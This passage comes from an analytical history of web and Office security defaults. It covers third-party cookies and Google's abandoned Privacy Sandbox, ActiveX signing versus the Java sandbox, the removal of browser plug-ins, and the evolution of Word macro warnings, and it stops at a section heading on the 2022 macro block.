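Dan Jaye, who worked in the advertising industry, proposed a compromise called certified cookies. Auditors would check how a company used the information it collected, and the browser would accept or refuse its cookies according to the user's preferences. The working group was interested in adding this to the default, but not in replacing the default with it. The revised standard, RFC 2965, was published in October 2000 and kept the default.

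Netscape and Microsoft never adopted it. Netscape added a setting that let users refuse third-party cookies, but left it off by default. Kristol attributes this to the companies' commercial interests. Both were giving their browsers away to win market share while selling server software to businesses. Those businesses wanted targeted advertising, and the browser companies were unlikely to anger them for the sake of people who used the browsers for free.

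Kristol was inferring the companies' motives, and he was not neutral about a standard that had taken five years to write. The companies also had technical reasons to ignore it. Internet Explorer misread the new cookies defined in RFC 2109, and by the time the IETF had published a fix, online shops had invested in software that used Netscape's original format. But these problems do not explain why the browsers accepted third-party cookies by default, because either company could have refused them while keeping the old format, as Netscape's own setting did. Montulli later recalled deciding alone, in 1996, that Netscape's browser would keep accepting them, so company strategy may have mattered less than Kristol thought.

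The danger Holtman had described soon became real. In January 2000, the press reported that DoubleClick, which was merging with the database marketing company Abacus Direct, had compiled profiles of 100,000 internet users without their knowledge and intended to sell the profiles. The news led to a federal investigation.

### Safari, Firefox and Chrome

Apple's Safari came much closer to the 1997 rule. According to the security news site WeLiveSecurity (2022), Safari restricted third-party cookies by default from its early years, and Apple strengthened its tracking prevention in 2020. Mozilla planned a stricter default for Firefox in 2013 but abandoned the plan. In 2019, Firefox began blocking cookies from known trackers, and in 2022 Mozilla rolled out partitioning for third-party cookies.

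The table draws on Beugin, Barford and McDaniel (2026), in *Longitudinal Adoption and Deprecation of the Privacy Sandbox Web APIs*, for the browsers' defaults.

| Browser | Owner's main source of income | Default for third-party cookies |
|---|---|---|
| Safari | Apple sells devices and services | Blocks them, with a few exceptions |
| Firefox | Mozilla receives payments from search companies, chiefly Google | Blocks known trackers and partitions other cookies |
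| Brave | Brave sells its own ads and subscriptions | Blocks them, but allows temporary partitioned storage |
| Chrome | Google sells advertising | Accepts them |

In January 2020, Google said Chrome would phase out third-party cookies within two years. It was already developing replacements, called Privacy Sandbox, that moved much of the work of advertising into the browser. With Topics, for example, Chrome sorted the sites a person had visited into broad categories of interest and shared a few of those categories with advertisers, sometimes including a random one. Advertisers could learn that someone liked running without learning which sites the person had read. With Protected Audience, Chrome itself ran the auction that decided which ad to show.

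In June 2021, Google postponed the deadline to late 2023, and in July 2022 it postponed it again to the second half of 2024, according to the web analytics company Plausible. In January 2024, Chrome restricted third-party cookies for 1% of its users. That April, Google said it would miss the deadline again, and in July it gave up on the phase-out. It planned instead to have Chrome ask users whether to allow the cookies, but dropped that plan in April 2025. Google said it was encouraged that the advertising industry was taking privacy more seriously, according to an article posted on downes.ca. In October 2025, it announced that it would retire most of the replacements.

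Beugin and colleagues used Chrome's public usage statistics to trace how widely websites adopted the replacements. Use rose in mid-2023, when Google made them generally available and said it would start restricting cookies in early 2024. It had leveled off by the third quarter of 2024, when Google canceled the phase-out. At their peaks, Topics appeared in no more than 14% of page loads and Protected Audience in no more than 5.7%. The timing suggests that many companies were preparing for the deadline and lost interest once Google canceled it, though Beugin and colleagues could not observe their reasons.

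In late 2026, Chrome still accepts third-party cookies unless the user blocks them in its privacy settings. InternetUA's *У Chrome можна вимкнути активність у вебі та блокувати сторонні cookie* (2026) explained how to do this in October. *The Rise and Fall of Google's Privacy Sandbox* (Grib, Verna and colleagues, 2026) reports that 75% of 10,000 popular websites, visited weekly over six months, still used ordinary third-party cookies. Half the sites used partitioned cookies, the only replacement in the study to spread widely. But Beugin and colleagues found that, on average, just 6.7% of third-party cookies were partitioned, so most could still link visits to different sites.

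### Would blocking have strengthened Google?

Advertising companies argued that blocking third-party cookies in Chrome would help Google and hurt them. Google learns a great deal about people through its own services, such as Search and YouTube, and doesn't need third-party cookies for this. A smaller advertising company gets most of its information about people from other companies' sites, so it would lose much more. It would also have to rely on replacements that Google had designed and built into Chrome.

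Montulli supports phasing out third-party cookies but has raised a similar concern. In TechHQ's *Web cookies creator says they were invented for privacy, not tracking*, he warned that turning off third-party cookies could cut small websites off from targeted advertising and give more power to Apple, Google and Meta. Grib and colleagues cite research in which Google-owned domains started the vast majority of early Protected Audience auctions. This gives some support to the worry about Google, but it could also mean that other companies saw little reason to join.

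Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) began investigating Google's plans in January 2021, and Google made commitments to address the agency's concerns. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that the CMA ordered a pause before Google abandoned the phase-out in July 2024. *Google's cookie plan crumbles after regulators and advertisers refuse to bite* (Meyer, 2024), published in *Fortune* the day after the reversal, attributed it to resistance from regulators and advertisers. The CMA released Google from its commitments in October 2025, when Google was retiring most of the replacements for the cookies. In trying to protect competition, the CMA had helped delay a stricter privacy default, though Google made the final decision to keep the cookies.

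### The SameSite default

In 2020, the year of its promise, Google also began tightening another cookie default in Chrome, and this time it completed the change. The change relied on a label called SameSite. *Same-site Cookies* (West and Goodwin, 2016), a draft standard by engineers from Google and Mozilla, describes how a server can add this label to a cookie to stop the browser from sending it with requests that come from other sites.

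Withholding the cookie helps against cross-site request forgery, because a bank that receives a forged transfer request without its cookie doesn't recognize the customer and refuses the transfer. At first, this protected only sites that used the label. Under the new default, Chrome treated an unlabeled cookie as restricted. It still sent the cookie when someone followed an ordinary link to a site, so people stayed signed in.

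The change could break sites that relied on the old behavior, and Google paused it during the pandemic before resuming it. Advertising companies could adapt fairly easily. Chrome would still accept their third-party cookies if they labeled them `SameSite=None` and sent them over encrypted connections. The new default therefore gave ordinary sites better protection against forged requests while still letting advertisers track people.

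### How much does Google's business explain?

The difference between Chrome and its competitors is consistent with advertising income leading Google to keep a looser default, but the browsers also differed in other ways. Chrome has far more users, so blocking cookies there would cost websites and advertisers more, and break more sites, than the same change in Firefox or Brave. Safari had restricted these cookies since its early years, which gave websites a long time to adapt. Google was trying to change a default that much of the web's advertising already depended on.

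The companies with stricter browsers also had commercial motives. Apple and Brave use privacy to attract customers, much as Arce's model predicts for smaller competitors. Apple and Mozilla also receive money from Google for sending it searches, so neither is independent of advertising. But search ads can respond to what a person has just typed, so they depend less on tracking that person across other sites. Mozilla's retreat in 2013 fits the pattern less well, because Mozilla gave up on a stricter default even though it did not own a large advertising network.

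The regulator's influence is also hard to separate from Google's business. The CMA had reason to investigate because Google owned both the leading browser and a large advertising business. Apple could restrict third-party cookies in Safari without raising the same conflict of interest.

It is also unclear which default would have made Google more money. Google sells ads on other companies' websites, and third-party cookies make those ads more valuable. But its competitors argued that blocking the cookies would hurt them more than Google and bring Google new business. If they were right, the 2020 promise served Google's commercial interests, and pressure from competitors and the CMA helped stop Google from keeping it.

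Comparing Google's two cookie changes avoids some of these difficulties because both involved the same company and browser. Google completed the SameSite change, which left advertisers' tracking intact, but abandoned its plan to remove third-party cookies, which threatened that tracking. This supports a commercial explanation, but the SameSite change was also much easier for websites to handle and didn't require a new system for selling ads.

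The evidence from 1997 is more direct. Merriman told the IETF that the strict default would hurt advertising networks, and Goland objected to its cost for browser makers. Netscape and Microsoft kept the looser default, even though neither depended on advertising the way Google does now. If Kristol was right, they kept it because their paying customers wanted it.

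## Browser plug-ins: ActiveX, Java and Flash

In 1996, while engineers were still drafting the cookie standard, browser companies were competing over a riskier feature that let web pages run complete programs on a visitor's computer. JavaScript was too slow and limited for video, games or spreadsheets. Netscape's browser included Sun Microsystems' Java, which confined programs to a sandbox. Microsoft offered ActiveX, which gave each program all the user's permissions and left the user to decide which programs to accept.

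Java programs on web pages, called applets, started as soon as the page opened, without asking the user. Sun therefore had to assume that any applet might be hostile. *HotJava(tm)*, a security document for Sun's browser, calls importing code over a network "an open invitation to security problems." The Java software checked an applet's code before running it, and a component called the security manager then refused dangerous requests. An applet could animate a chart but could not open files on the user's disk. Lem Bingley complained in the trade magazine *Software Futures* in 1997 that applets also couldn't save or print the user's work.

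*Java Security* (Dean, Felten and Wallach, 1996) reported a significant number of flaws in the Java sandbox in HotJava and Netscape's browser. Some were programming errors, and others came from unintended interactions between browser features. But Sun and Netscape could repair such flaws without giving applets more power.

### ActiveX and the contest with Netscape

Microsoft announced ActiveX on March 12, 1996, at a developers' conference in San Francisco (Microsoft, 1996). The company was well behind Netscape in the browser market. MacManus reports in *1996*, a history of that year's browser contest, that Bill Gates described Microsoft's share as "fairly low today" and said the goal was a majority.

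ActiveX controls were a revised version of components that developers already used in Windows programs. Thousands existed, so developers could add animations, video players or spreadsheets to web pages without building them from scratch. More than 100 companies backed the plan, and Microsoft gave a development kit to more than 4,000 developers at the conference. The announcement details all of this but does not discuss security.

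This fits Anderson's argument that a platform company in a race puts developers first. Compatibility is also a plausible explanation, because the existing controls were ordinary Windows code written to run with access to the whole machine. Bingley noted that Microsoft's approach preserved developers' investment in languages and components, whereas Java made them start again. The two explanations are hard to separate here, because a strict sandbox would have broken the ready-made controls, which were Microsoft's main advantage over Java.

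### What a signature proves

Microsoft responded to the security problem with Authenticode, a system for signing programs. Suppose a company, Bright Games, wants to publish a chess control. It applies to VeriSign, a firm that checks identities, and pays $400 a year for a certificate (individuals paid $20). Bright Games then runs its finished code through a formula that produces a digest, a short string that changes if anyone alters the code. It encrypts the digest with a private key that only it holds, and attaches the result and the certificate to the control.

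When someone opens a page containing the chess game, Internet Explorer decrypts the digest with the public key in the certificate and computes a new digest from the downloaded code. If the two match, the browser shows the certificate and lets the user decide whether to install the control. If someone has added a virus to the code since Bright Games signed it, the digests will differ.

A match proves that someone with Bright Games's private key signed this exact code, but not that the code is harmless or well written. The table shows how the check worked under Internet Explorer 3.0's default setting, which blocked unsigned controls.

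| Control | Result of the check | Danger if the user accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| Has no signature | Blocked | None, because it never runs |
| Altered after its author signed it | Blocked | None, because it never runs |
| Signed by an author who means harm | Passes | The author can do anything the user can |
| Signed by an honest author who made a mistake | Passes | A hostile page may be able to misuse it |
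| Signed by an impostor with a genuine certificate | Passes | The impostor can do anything the user can |

A developer could make the mistake in the fourth row without meaning harm. *A Comparison between Java and ActiveX Security* (Hopwood, 1997) examines a signed control called IntraApp, which let a company's employees start programs by clicking icons on an internal web page. The page supplied the list of programs, so an attacker's page could load IntraApp, show a harmless-looking icon and run the attacker's program when the user clicked. IntraApp worked as its author intended, and Microsoft had displayed it for months in its online gallery of controls.

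Impostors could also get certificates. In January 2001, VeriSign issued two in the name "Microsoft Corporation" to someone who falsely claimed to work there, according to a Microsoft security bulletin.

Microsoft described Authenticode inconsistently. In the August press release launching it with VeriSign, Microsoft (1996) said that the two companies' technologies would "protect against the spread of malicious code." Microsoft's *Frequently Asked Questions About Authenticode* (1996) was more careful, explaining that a signature identifies the publisher but does not imply that the publisher is liable for damage. Applicants for a certificate did have to pledge not to sign malicious code.

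In "How Does Java Security Stack Up?", from *Securing Java* (1999), Gary McGraw and Edward Felten objected that ActiveX could not enforce any limits on a control once the user had approved it. After one wrong approval, a hostile control could change the browser's settings to let in all later attacks. They also doubted that a dialog box would make people careful. Felten used to say that, offered a choice between security and dancing pigs, "users will pick dancing pigs every time."

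### Fred McLain's Exploder

Fred McLain, a programmer in the Seattle area, set out to show that ActiveX was dangerous. On June 17, 1996, he posted a control called Exploder on his website. It waited ten seconds, then shut down Windows 95 and, on computers whose power management supported it, switched off the machine. Simson Garfinkel, a technology writer, invited readers to try it after saving any open files.

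On August 23, ten days after the release of Internet Explorer 3.0, McLain signed Exploder with his own VeriSign certificate. Authenticode now worked as Microsoft had designed it, correctly showing visitors that McLain had published the control and that nobody had tampered with it. The control shut down the computers of visitors who accepted it.

Microsoft replied in *What Is the Exploder Control and How Does It Relate to Authenticode?* (1996, updated September 3). It accepted that a sandbox was often the right approach, but argued that developers also needed a way to offer "a richer, fuller-featured application that goes beyond the safe sandbox." It said users of such programs needed to know whom to hold accountable. Microsoft added that Netscape and Sun had announced plans for signed code that could step outside the Java sandbox.

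It also criticized Netscape for not checking signatures. Navigator 3.0 users could install an unsigned plug-in as easily as a signed one, while Internet Explorer refused unsigned controls unless someone changed the setting. The criticism was fair, but Navigator users had to find and install a plug-in by hand. Internet Explorer fetched controls when a page called for them, so its users had to decide whether to install them while reading the web.

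After several weeks of argument, VeriSign revoked McLain's certificate, saying he had broken his pledge. O'Reilly's *ActiveX and Authenticode* explains that this made little difference at first, because Internet Explorer 3.0 could not check for revoked certificates. Microsoft soon added the check in version 3.0.1. Supporters of ActiveX thought the episode proved that accountability worked, since VeriSign had identified the culprit and withdrawn his certificate. Critics replied that VeriSign could do so only because McLain had been open about his actions. A less honest programmer could have planted a virus that did nothing visible for weeks.

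Bingley reported a similar point from Felten. Suppose a user accepts a control from one company, and seconds later something erases the disk. The new control may have done it, or a control accepted days earlier from another company may have done it after a delay. The evidence was erased with the disk, so the user cannot tell whom to blame. Accountability would have required secure records of what each control did, which consumer software in 1997 didn't keep.

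VeriSign's power to revoke certificates also helped only if VeriSign used it. Nearly nine years after Exploder, *How VeriSign Could Stop Drive-By Downloads* (Edelman, 2005) described ActiveX pop-ups as still a major source of unwanted software on older versions of Windows. The pop-ups appeared only for installers with valid signatures, so VeriSign could have stopped many of them by revoking certificates.

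But Microsoft was right about its rivals. Version 1.1 of Sun's Java development kit introduced signed applets. According to its documentation, Sun's applet viewer gave an applet signed by a trusted party the same full rights as a program already on the computer. McGraw and Felten wrote that developers were "chomping at the bit" for applets that could do more, and that writing code for the original sandbox was "a pain." In *The Base Java Security Model*, part of *Securing Java*, they observed that the sandbox had gone from a rule for every applet to only a default. Java 2 later made the exceptions narrower. A company could, for example, let an applet use one internal database and nothing else.

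### Netscape's plug-in interface

Netscape ran outside programs through its own interface, NPAPI (the Netscape Plug-in Application Programming Interface), introduced in Navigator 2.0. Other browsers adopted it, and it outlasted Netscape. To show a Flash video, for example, the browser loaded Adobe's Flash Player, assigned it a rectangle on the page and passed it the video file. Flash Player then drew the picture and responded to clicks.

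Flash Player was ordinary machine code, so it could also open files and network connections without going through the browser. The same-origin policy applied inside a plug-in only if the plug-in's maker enforced it, which is why Flash had its own policy files for reading data across sites. The Java plug-in ran applets in a sandbox, but the Java software itself had all the user's permissions. An attacker who found a flaw in it could escape the sandbox and take over the user's account.

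Plug-ins became a more obvious gap when Google released Chrome in 2008. Chrome handled web pages in a sandboxed process, so an attacker who exploited a flaw there could not read the user's files or install software. In *The Security Architecture of the Chromium Browser*, Barth, Jackson and Reis tested this design against a year of published flaws in Internet Explorer, Firefox and Safari. Of 54 flaws that let an attacker run any code, the sandbox would have contained 38, or about 70%.

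But Chrome ran plug-ins outside this sandbox by default, with the user's full privileges. Google's engineers worried that confining them would break existing websites. Flash, for example, needed the camera and microphone, and wrote to the disk to update itself. An experimental setting put plug-ins in the sandbox, at the risk of instability. Barth and colleagues acknowledged that attackers could use flaws in plug-ins to install malware. They explained that they accepted this risk because users demand compatibility, since a browser is only as useful as the sites it can display.

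Google's engineers warned Chrome extension developers about the same danger. According to Chromium Code Reviews' *Docs polish*, they called NPAPI "a really big hammer" and required a manual review of any extension that used it.

### Attacks through Java and Flash

Criminals attacked plug-ins with exploit kits, packages of ready-made code placed on web pages to try known flaws on each visitor. In 2013, Java accounted for between 84.6% and 98.5% of the exploit-kit attacks that Microsoft's security software detected each month, according to the company's *Internet Explorer begins blocking out-of-date ActiveX controls* (2014). Oracle, which by then owned Java, may already have fixed many of the flaws, but users often didn't install the new versions.

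Oracle and Microsoft tightened their rules in 2014. In January, Oracle began requiring every applet to be signed by default, whereas applets had once needed a signature only to run outside the sandbox. Microsoft planned to have Internet Explorer block old versions of Java from August 12, but delayed the block by 30 days after customers objected. Home users could still bypass it by clicking "Run this time," and it did not apply to companies' internal sites.

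Attackers then turned to Flash. In some quarters of 2014, Java made up almost half of the malicious objects that Microsoft's software detected on web pages, but by the end of 2015 its share was negligible (Microsoft, 2016). Flash's share rose from 93.3% in the first quarter of 2015 to 99.2% that fall.

These are shares of detected attacks, so they don't measure how many computers criminals took over. Flash's share would have risen as Java's fell even if the number of Flash attacks had stayed the same. Microsoft also competed with both Oracle and Adobe. Still, the figures show that plug-ins were the main target on malicious pages for at least three years.

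### Removing NPAPI from Chrome

Google worked on containing plug-ins before it tried to remove them. Evans, Tinnes and Zalewski (2010), of its security team, said Chrome would start refusing to run some out-of-date plug-ins and warn users before running rare ones. They also described Pepper, a new plug-in interface that made sandboxing easier. Google and Adobe spent about two years moving Flash to Pepper, and in August 2012 eWeek reported that all Chrome users on Windows had the Pepper version.

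In September 2013, Google's *Saying Goodbye to Our Old Friend NPAPI* announced that Chrome would drop NPAPI, an old plug-in interface that Google blamed for crashes, security incidents and overly complex code. Google estimated that only six NPAPI plug-ins had been used by more than 5% of users in the previous month. The change did not affect Flash, because Chrome's built-in version no longer used NPAPI.

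From January 2014, Chrome blocked NPAPI plug-ins unless the user clicked to allow them. Google temporarily exempted the most popular ones, except any it already blocked for security reasons. The Chromium Projects' *NPAPI deprecation*, a guide for developers, says that the list of exemptions was "based entirely on usage" and that developers could not apply to have other plug-ins added. A little-used plug-in with a perfect security record was therefore blocked before a popular one with flaws.

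Schuh (2014), in *The Final Countdown for NPAPI*, published the share of Chrome users who ran each of the six plug-ins in a month.

| Plug-in | September 2013 | May 2014 | October 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silverlight (Microsoft) | 15% | 13.3% | 11% |
| Google Talk | 8.7% | 8.7% | 7% |
| Java (Oracle) | 8.9% | 7.2% | 3.7% |
| Facebook video | 6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Unity (games) | 9.1% | 3.1% | 1.9% |
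| Google Earth | 9.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Schuh cited this decline as a reason to go ahead, but Google had helped to cause it. Google's announcement gave developers a reason to leave NPAPI, and in mid-2014 the company made blocked plug-ins harder to turn back on, to discourage developers from using them. The table doesn't show how much of the decline would have happened anyway. Google probably caused Google Earth's fall from 9.1% to 0.1% in eight months, since users rarely abandon a product that fast.

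Google had first hoped to finish by the end of 2014, but some plug-in makers needed longer. It ended the exemptions in January 2015 and switched NPAPI off by default in April, with an override for companies and advanced users. In September 2015, Chrome 45 removed the override, which had been the last way to run these plug-ins.

### Apple's refusal and the end of Flash

Apple never allowed Flash on the iPhone. Steve Jobs explained why in an open letter, *Thoughts on Flash*, published in April 2010. He cited a report from the security company Symantec that Flash had one of the worst security records of 2009, and said Flash was the leading cause of crashes on Macs. He also complained about battery life. An iPhone could play video for up to ten hours using its built-in decoder chip, but for less than five if it had to decode the video in software, as it did for most Flash sites.

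Jobs gave what he called "the most important reason" last. Adobe wanted developers to use Flash to write iPhone apps that would also run on other companies' phones. Those developers could then use each new iPhone feature only after Adobe supported it. "We cannot be at the mercy of a third party," Jobs wrote. In the *Fortune* article *Steve Jobs’ Flash manifesto*, Elmer-DeWitt (2010) called this passage the heart of the matter.

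Adobe said that Apple's real motive was to protect its App Store. Jobs denied this and said the decision was based on technology. But his main argument was about who would control the tools that iPhone developers depended on, which is a business concern as well as a technical one. He also wrote that Apple sold more devices because it had the best apps. Security was probably a sincere reason, since Flash's problems were well documented, but by Jobs's own account it was not the decisive one.

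On desktop computers, Flash lasted another decade. About 80% of Chrome's desktop users visited a site with Flash every day in 2014, and only 17% did in July 2017, according to Google's *Saying goodbye to Flash in Chrome*. Here too Google had pushed the figure down by requiring sites, from late 2016, to ask permission before running Flash in Chrome. Krebs on Security (2017) called the speed of the decline remarkable.

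That month, Adobe's *Flash & the Future of Interactive Content* (2017) announced that the company would stop updating and distributing Flash Player at the end of 2020. Adobe said open web standards could now do most of what plug-ins had done. It promised security patches until the end, but did not give security as a reason for ending Flash.

### What made removal possible

Browser companies had a good security reason to remove plug-ins, but security doesn't explain why they waited so long or the order in which they removed them. McLain had demonstrated the danger of full-powered web programs in 1996, and Google's engineers had described the risk from plug-ins when Chrome was new. Flash was the most attacked plug-in of 2015, but it was also by far the most widely used, and it outlived NPAPI in Chrome by five years. Moving Flash to Pepper had made it safer in Chrome, which weakens the comparison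 somewhat, but Adobe and the browser companies kept supporting Flash until most sites had stopped using it.

Replacements for plug-ins mattered more. By 2013, browsers could play video, draw three-dimensional graphics and carry video calls without a plug-in. They were also gaining support for copy-protected films, a common reason for using Silverlight. Google's guide for developers listed a replacement for each common use of NPAPI. Browser companies had in effect met the demand that created plug-ins by building the same features into the browser, where its own protections could cover them.

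Phones gave websites a reason to stop relying on plug-ins. Mobile browsers didn't support NPAPI, and a site that relied on Flash couldn't show its videos or games on an iPhone. Once its owners had built a version for phones, they could use it on desktop computers too. Apple's refusal to support Flash on the iPhone weakened Flash far beyond Apple's own products, whatever Apple's motives were. When Google explained why it thought the web was ready to drop NPAPI, the first reason it listed was that phones didn't support it.

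Google also stood to gain from the removal of Silverlight, Java and Unity, which let developers build programs that ran in many browsers but depended on another company's software. Without these plug-ins, developers would write for the browser itself, and Google made the leading one. The alternatives it recommended included its own Native Client, for running fast compiled code in Chrome, and Chrome Apps. The one major plug-in that survived in Chrome ran on an interface Google had designed.

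But Google gave up two of its own popular plug-ins, Google Talk and Google Earth, and most of the replacements were open standards that its competitors could use. Other browser makers were also restricting plug-ins. Mozilla planned to make users click before running any plug-in except the current version of Flash. Microsoft left ActiveX out of Edge, its new browser for Windows 10, nearly 20 years after using ActiveX to win developers from Netscape. Google's interest in weakening rival platforms may have made its decision easier, but companies without that interest made similar decisions. Removing plug-ins also did not threaten Google's main income, unlike its later plan to remove third-party cookies.

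## Macros in Microsoft Office documents

While browser companies were letting web pages run programs, Microsoft was letting Office documents run small programs called macros. Christman, Kolencik and colleagues (2002) give a simple example in *Microsoft Office 2000 Executable Content Security Risks and Countermeasures*, a guide from the US National Security Agency (NSA). Printing only the current page in Word took four mouse clicks. A user could record those clicks as a macro, attach it to a toolbar button and then print the page with one click. Companies wrote much larger macros that linked data across several programs.

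Word could also run a macro as soon as someone opened the document, if the macro was named AutoOpen. The macro had the same access as that person, so it could delete their files, change their settings or send email in their name.

Until then, people had assumed they could catch a virus only by running a program file, according to Check Point Research's *The Death of “Please Enable Macros” and What it Means* (2022). They thought of documents as something to read. Macros let documents run code as well, but documents looked the same as before, and people kept exchanging them freely.

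### Concept and Melissa

The researcher Joel McNamara wrote the first document virus in 1994 and kept it private. In 1995, an unknown author released a similar one called Concept. *Throwback Thursday* (Muttik, 1999) describes how most Word viruses of the period spread. When someone opened an infected document, its macro copied itself into Normal.dot, a template that Word loads every time it starts. The macro could then copy itself into other documents the person worked on, and it reached new computers when the person shared them.

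Concept did little except display a strange dialog box. But it reportedly accounted for half of all virus infections by late 1997, and it got onto CDs that Microsoft issued.

Melissa, released in March 1999, also spread by email. Its macro sent the infected document to the first 50 people in the victim's contact list, so it came from someone they knew. According to Check Point Research, the traffic brought networks to a halt and reportedly caused $1.1 billion in damage. Melissa's author received a 20-month prison sentence.

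### How the default changed

*Who Needs to Exploit Vulnerabilities When You Have Macros?* (Dormann, 2016) compares the macro warnings in successive versions of Office. Will Dormann worked at CERT/CC, a Carnegie Mellon University center that coordinates responses to software flaws. The table combines his comparison with Microsoft's own documents to show what happened by default when someone opened a Word document containing a macro without a digital signature.

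| Version | Default | What the user had to do to run the macro |
|---|---|---|
| Word 97 | Word asked before opening the document | Click "Enable Macros" |
| Word 2000, 2002 and 2003 | Word disabled the macro and did not offer to run it | Lower the security level in a menu, or sign the macro |
| Word 2007 | Word disabled the macro and showed a warning bar | Click "Options," select "Enable this content" and click "OK" |
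| Word 2010 and 2013 | Word disabled the macro and showed a warning bar | Click "Enable Content" |
| Word since the 2022 change, for files from the internet | Word blocks the macro and shows a warning bar with no button to enable it | Open the file's properties in Windows and select "Unblock" |

The 1997 warning told users that some macros "may contain viruses that could harm your computer," and its default choice was to open the document without them. But the same warning appeared for every macro, including those that users had written themselves. It also had a checkbox that turned off all future warnings, and a company's administrators could not stop employees from ticking it. Christman and colleagues noted that Melissa did not need to bypass the warning, because so many people had turned it off or ignored it.

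Microsoft was also making macros more widely available. Office 97 gave its main programs a common macro language, Visual Basic for Applications (VBA). PowerPoint files could now contain macros, and the first PowerPoint viruses soon followed.

### The High setting

Office 2000 introduced three security levels. Low ran every macro without prompting the user, and Medium prompted the user first, much as Office 97 had. High disabled unsigned macros without offering to run them. If a macro had a valid signature from someone the user had not yet approved, Word prompted the user to choose whether to trust that person's macros from then on. Anyone could make a free certificate to sign macros for their own use.

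Sources disagree about which programs used High by default. Christman and colleagues list it as the default for Word, Excel and PowerPoint, and O'Reilly's *Office 2000 Security* gives it as the default without distinguishing between programs. But Microsoft (1999) named only Word in a white paper on Office 2000, explaining that most macro viruses spread through Word documents. Better Solutions' *Excel 2003 Macro Security* gives Medium as the Office 2000 default.

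Microsoft's paper is the best evidence, and it also suggests why Excel was different. Excel still supported an older kind of macro, called XLM or Excel 4.0, which nobody could sign and Excel could not fully disable. Under High, Excel therefore would not open any workbook that contained one. A High default would have broken these workbooks, which some companies and some of the add-ins that came with Excel still relied on.

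Office XP, released in May 2001, made High the default in all its programs (Microsoft, 2002). Jeanne Sheldon, a director in the Office team, said this spared people "a decision that's really impossible for the average user to make." Someone might trust the person who sent a document, but the sender might not know what macros it contained. Office 2003 kept the High default, according to the NSA guide *Microsoft Office XP/2003 Executable Content Security Risks and Countermeasures* (Sovereign, 2005).

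Even at the High setting, Office by default trusted all macros, signed or unsigned, in templates and add-ins that were already installed. A virus that got into Normal.dot could therefore still run.

### Why Microsoft kept macros

Microsoft valued macros because its customers and outside developers built on them. In its statement on Melissa, Microsoft (1999) described them as a way for "customers and developers to extend the functionality of Office." In a later recollection quoted by The Register (2020), Steven Sinofsky, who ran the Office business at the time of Melissa, called the macro capability it had used "a strategic aspect of the product" and a feature that large companies valued.

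The same account describes how a security restriction could disrupt customers' work. In May 2000, the ILOVEYOU worm spread through Outlook as a script attached to emails. Microsoft responded with an update that blocked dangerous attachments and restricted other programs' access to the address book. At the time, Microsoft quoted Sinofsky calling the update an "unprecedented step" because it limited popular features. The update also broke programs that companies had written to automate their work.

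This comes from the executive in charge, so it is good evidence that Microsoft had a commercial reason to keep macros. But it doesn't show that Microsoft weakened the default to please these customers. In the two years after Melissa, Microsoft made the default stricter, even though this meant customers had to sign their old macros or change their settings.

### The warning bar and the "Enable Content" button

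Office 2007 again let users decide whether to run unsigned macros. It still disabled them when a document opened, but clicking "Options" in a bar above the text now brought up an explanation of the danger and a choice to enable the macro. Dormann considered this arrangement reasonable. But it gave ordinary users back a decision that Sheldon had called impossible for them, so it was arguably a bigger loosening than the change that followed in 2010.

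Microsoft gave practical reasons for the bar. Earlier warnings had kept people from working on a document until they answered, and *Overview of security in the 2007 Office system* presents the change as a way to maintain productivity. In a set of slides, Microsoft also advised against starting with a "hard question," since people might read the document and find that they did not need the macro at all. Letting people read first was convenient, and it was also reasonable on security grounds. Dormann presumed that Microsoft also wanted to avoid "dialog fatigue," another name for prompt fatigue.

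In Office 2010, the bar had a single obvious button, "Enable Content." To see an explanation of what might happen, users had to click on the words "Macros have been disabled." Dormann, a security specialist, discovered this only late in writing the comparison. Office also saved the user's choice, so it did not prompt again when the user reopened the document. Dormann called the new design "a step backwards" for security.

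The evidence that Microsoft did this for commercial reasons is weak. Dormann only presumed that the company wanted to simplify the choices. In Albrecht's *Office 2010 Application Security*, a Microsoft security manager gave a usability reason for remembering which files users had trusted: "You are not less secure; you're just less annoyed." Microsoft also advertised that Office 2010 displayed "far fewer pop-up windows," so it expected the convenience to appeal to customers. But neither source mentions lost sales, a competitor's product or pressure from developers.

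### Was 2010 a tightening or a loosening?

Check Point Research gives almost the opposite account of 2010. It calls that year's changes the "final nail in the coffin" for the first generation of macro malware, because Office 2010 introduced Protected View. Protected View opens risky files, such as email attachments, in a read-only sandbox. Check Point Research says users had to click "enable editing" to run a macro.

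The two accounts describe different parts of Office 2010, and Check Point Research described two steps as one. According to Microsoft's *Security overview for Office 2010*, allowing editing took the document out of Protected View but did not run its macros. A second bar then appeared with an option to enable them. So Microsoft added a barrier for files from outside while making the macro prompt easier to accept.

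The combined effect on someone who received a malicious attachment was still small. Running its macro took three clicks in Office 2007 and two in Office 2010, which no longer showed the user an explanation of the danger. If the file did not open in Protected View, it took only one click. Protected View was more useful to people who only wanted to read an attachment, because they could do so without making a security decision.

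Protected View also cannot explain most of the decline that Check Point Research credits it with completing, because macro viruses had been fading since about 2000. Check Point Research says this happened because criminals had begun attacking computers for money and needed programs that could record keystrokes or steal card details, which were hard to write as macros. The High default may also have helped, but no one seems to have measured its effect.

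### The return of macro malware

In the early 2010s, criminals found that a macro could simply download and run a more capable program instead of stealing anything itself. By then, many people had learned not to open program files they received by email, but they still opened documents.

The remaining obstacle was the warning bar, and criminals got past it by telling people what to click. A typical document looked like an invoice or a court summons and contained a picture with instructions to enable editing and content to see the text. Tens of thousands of people followed them. Security specialists jokingly called users' willingness to click "CVE-0," as if it were a software flaw that nobody could fix.

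By May 2015, criminals were using macros to install malware such as Dridex and Dyre, according to Virus Bulletin's *You are your own threat model* (2015). CISA, a US government agency, warned that macro malware was resurging in *Increased Risks from Macro-Based Malware* (2016). Check Point Research began collecting these documents automatically in 2015 and eventually found hundreds of thousands, most of which installed a program called Emotet. Many had passed every scanner on VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus products.

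Dormann blamed the return partly on the "Enable Content" button and partly on the reliability of macros. An attack that exploits a programming error may work only on certain versions of Windows or Office, but macros worked as Microsoft designed them to. The timing fits both Dormann's criticism of the button and Check Point Research's explanation that criminals had discovered a new use for macros, and neither account separates the two causes.

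Administrators could already protect their own companies. Dormann pointed out that if ten people in a firm of 10,000 needed macros, there was no reason to let the other 9,990 run them. Office later gained a setting that blocked macros only in files from the internet, but it was off by default. Paul Ducklin of the security company Sophos observed in *Office macro security* that turning it on required either a system administrator or a user who knew how to edit Windows policies or the registry. Home users and small businesses were therefore the least likely to have it. Check Point Research concluded that only Microsoft could protect such users.

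### How the 2022 block works

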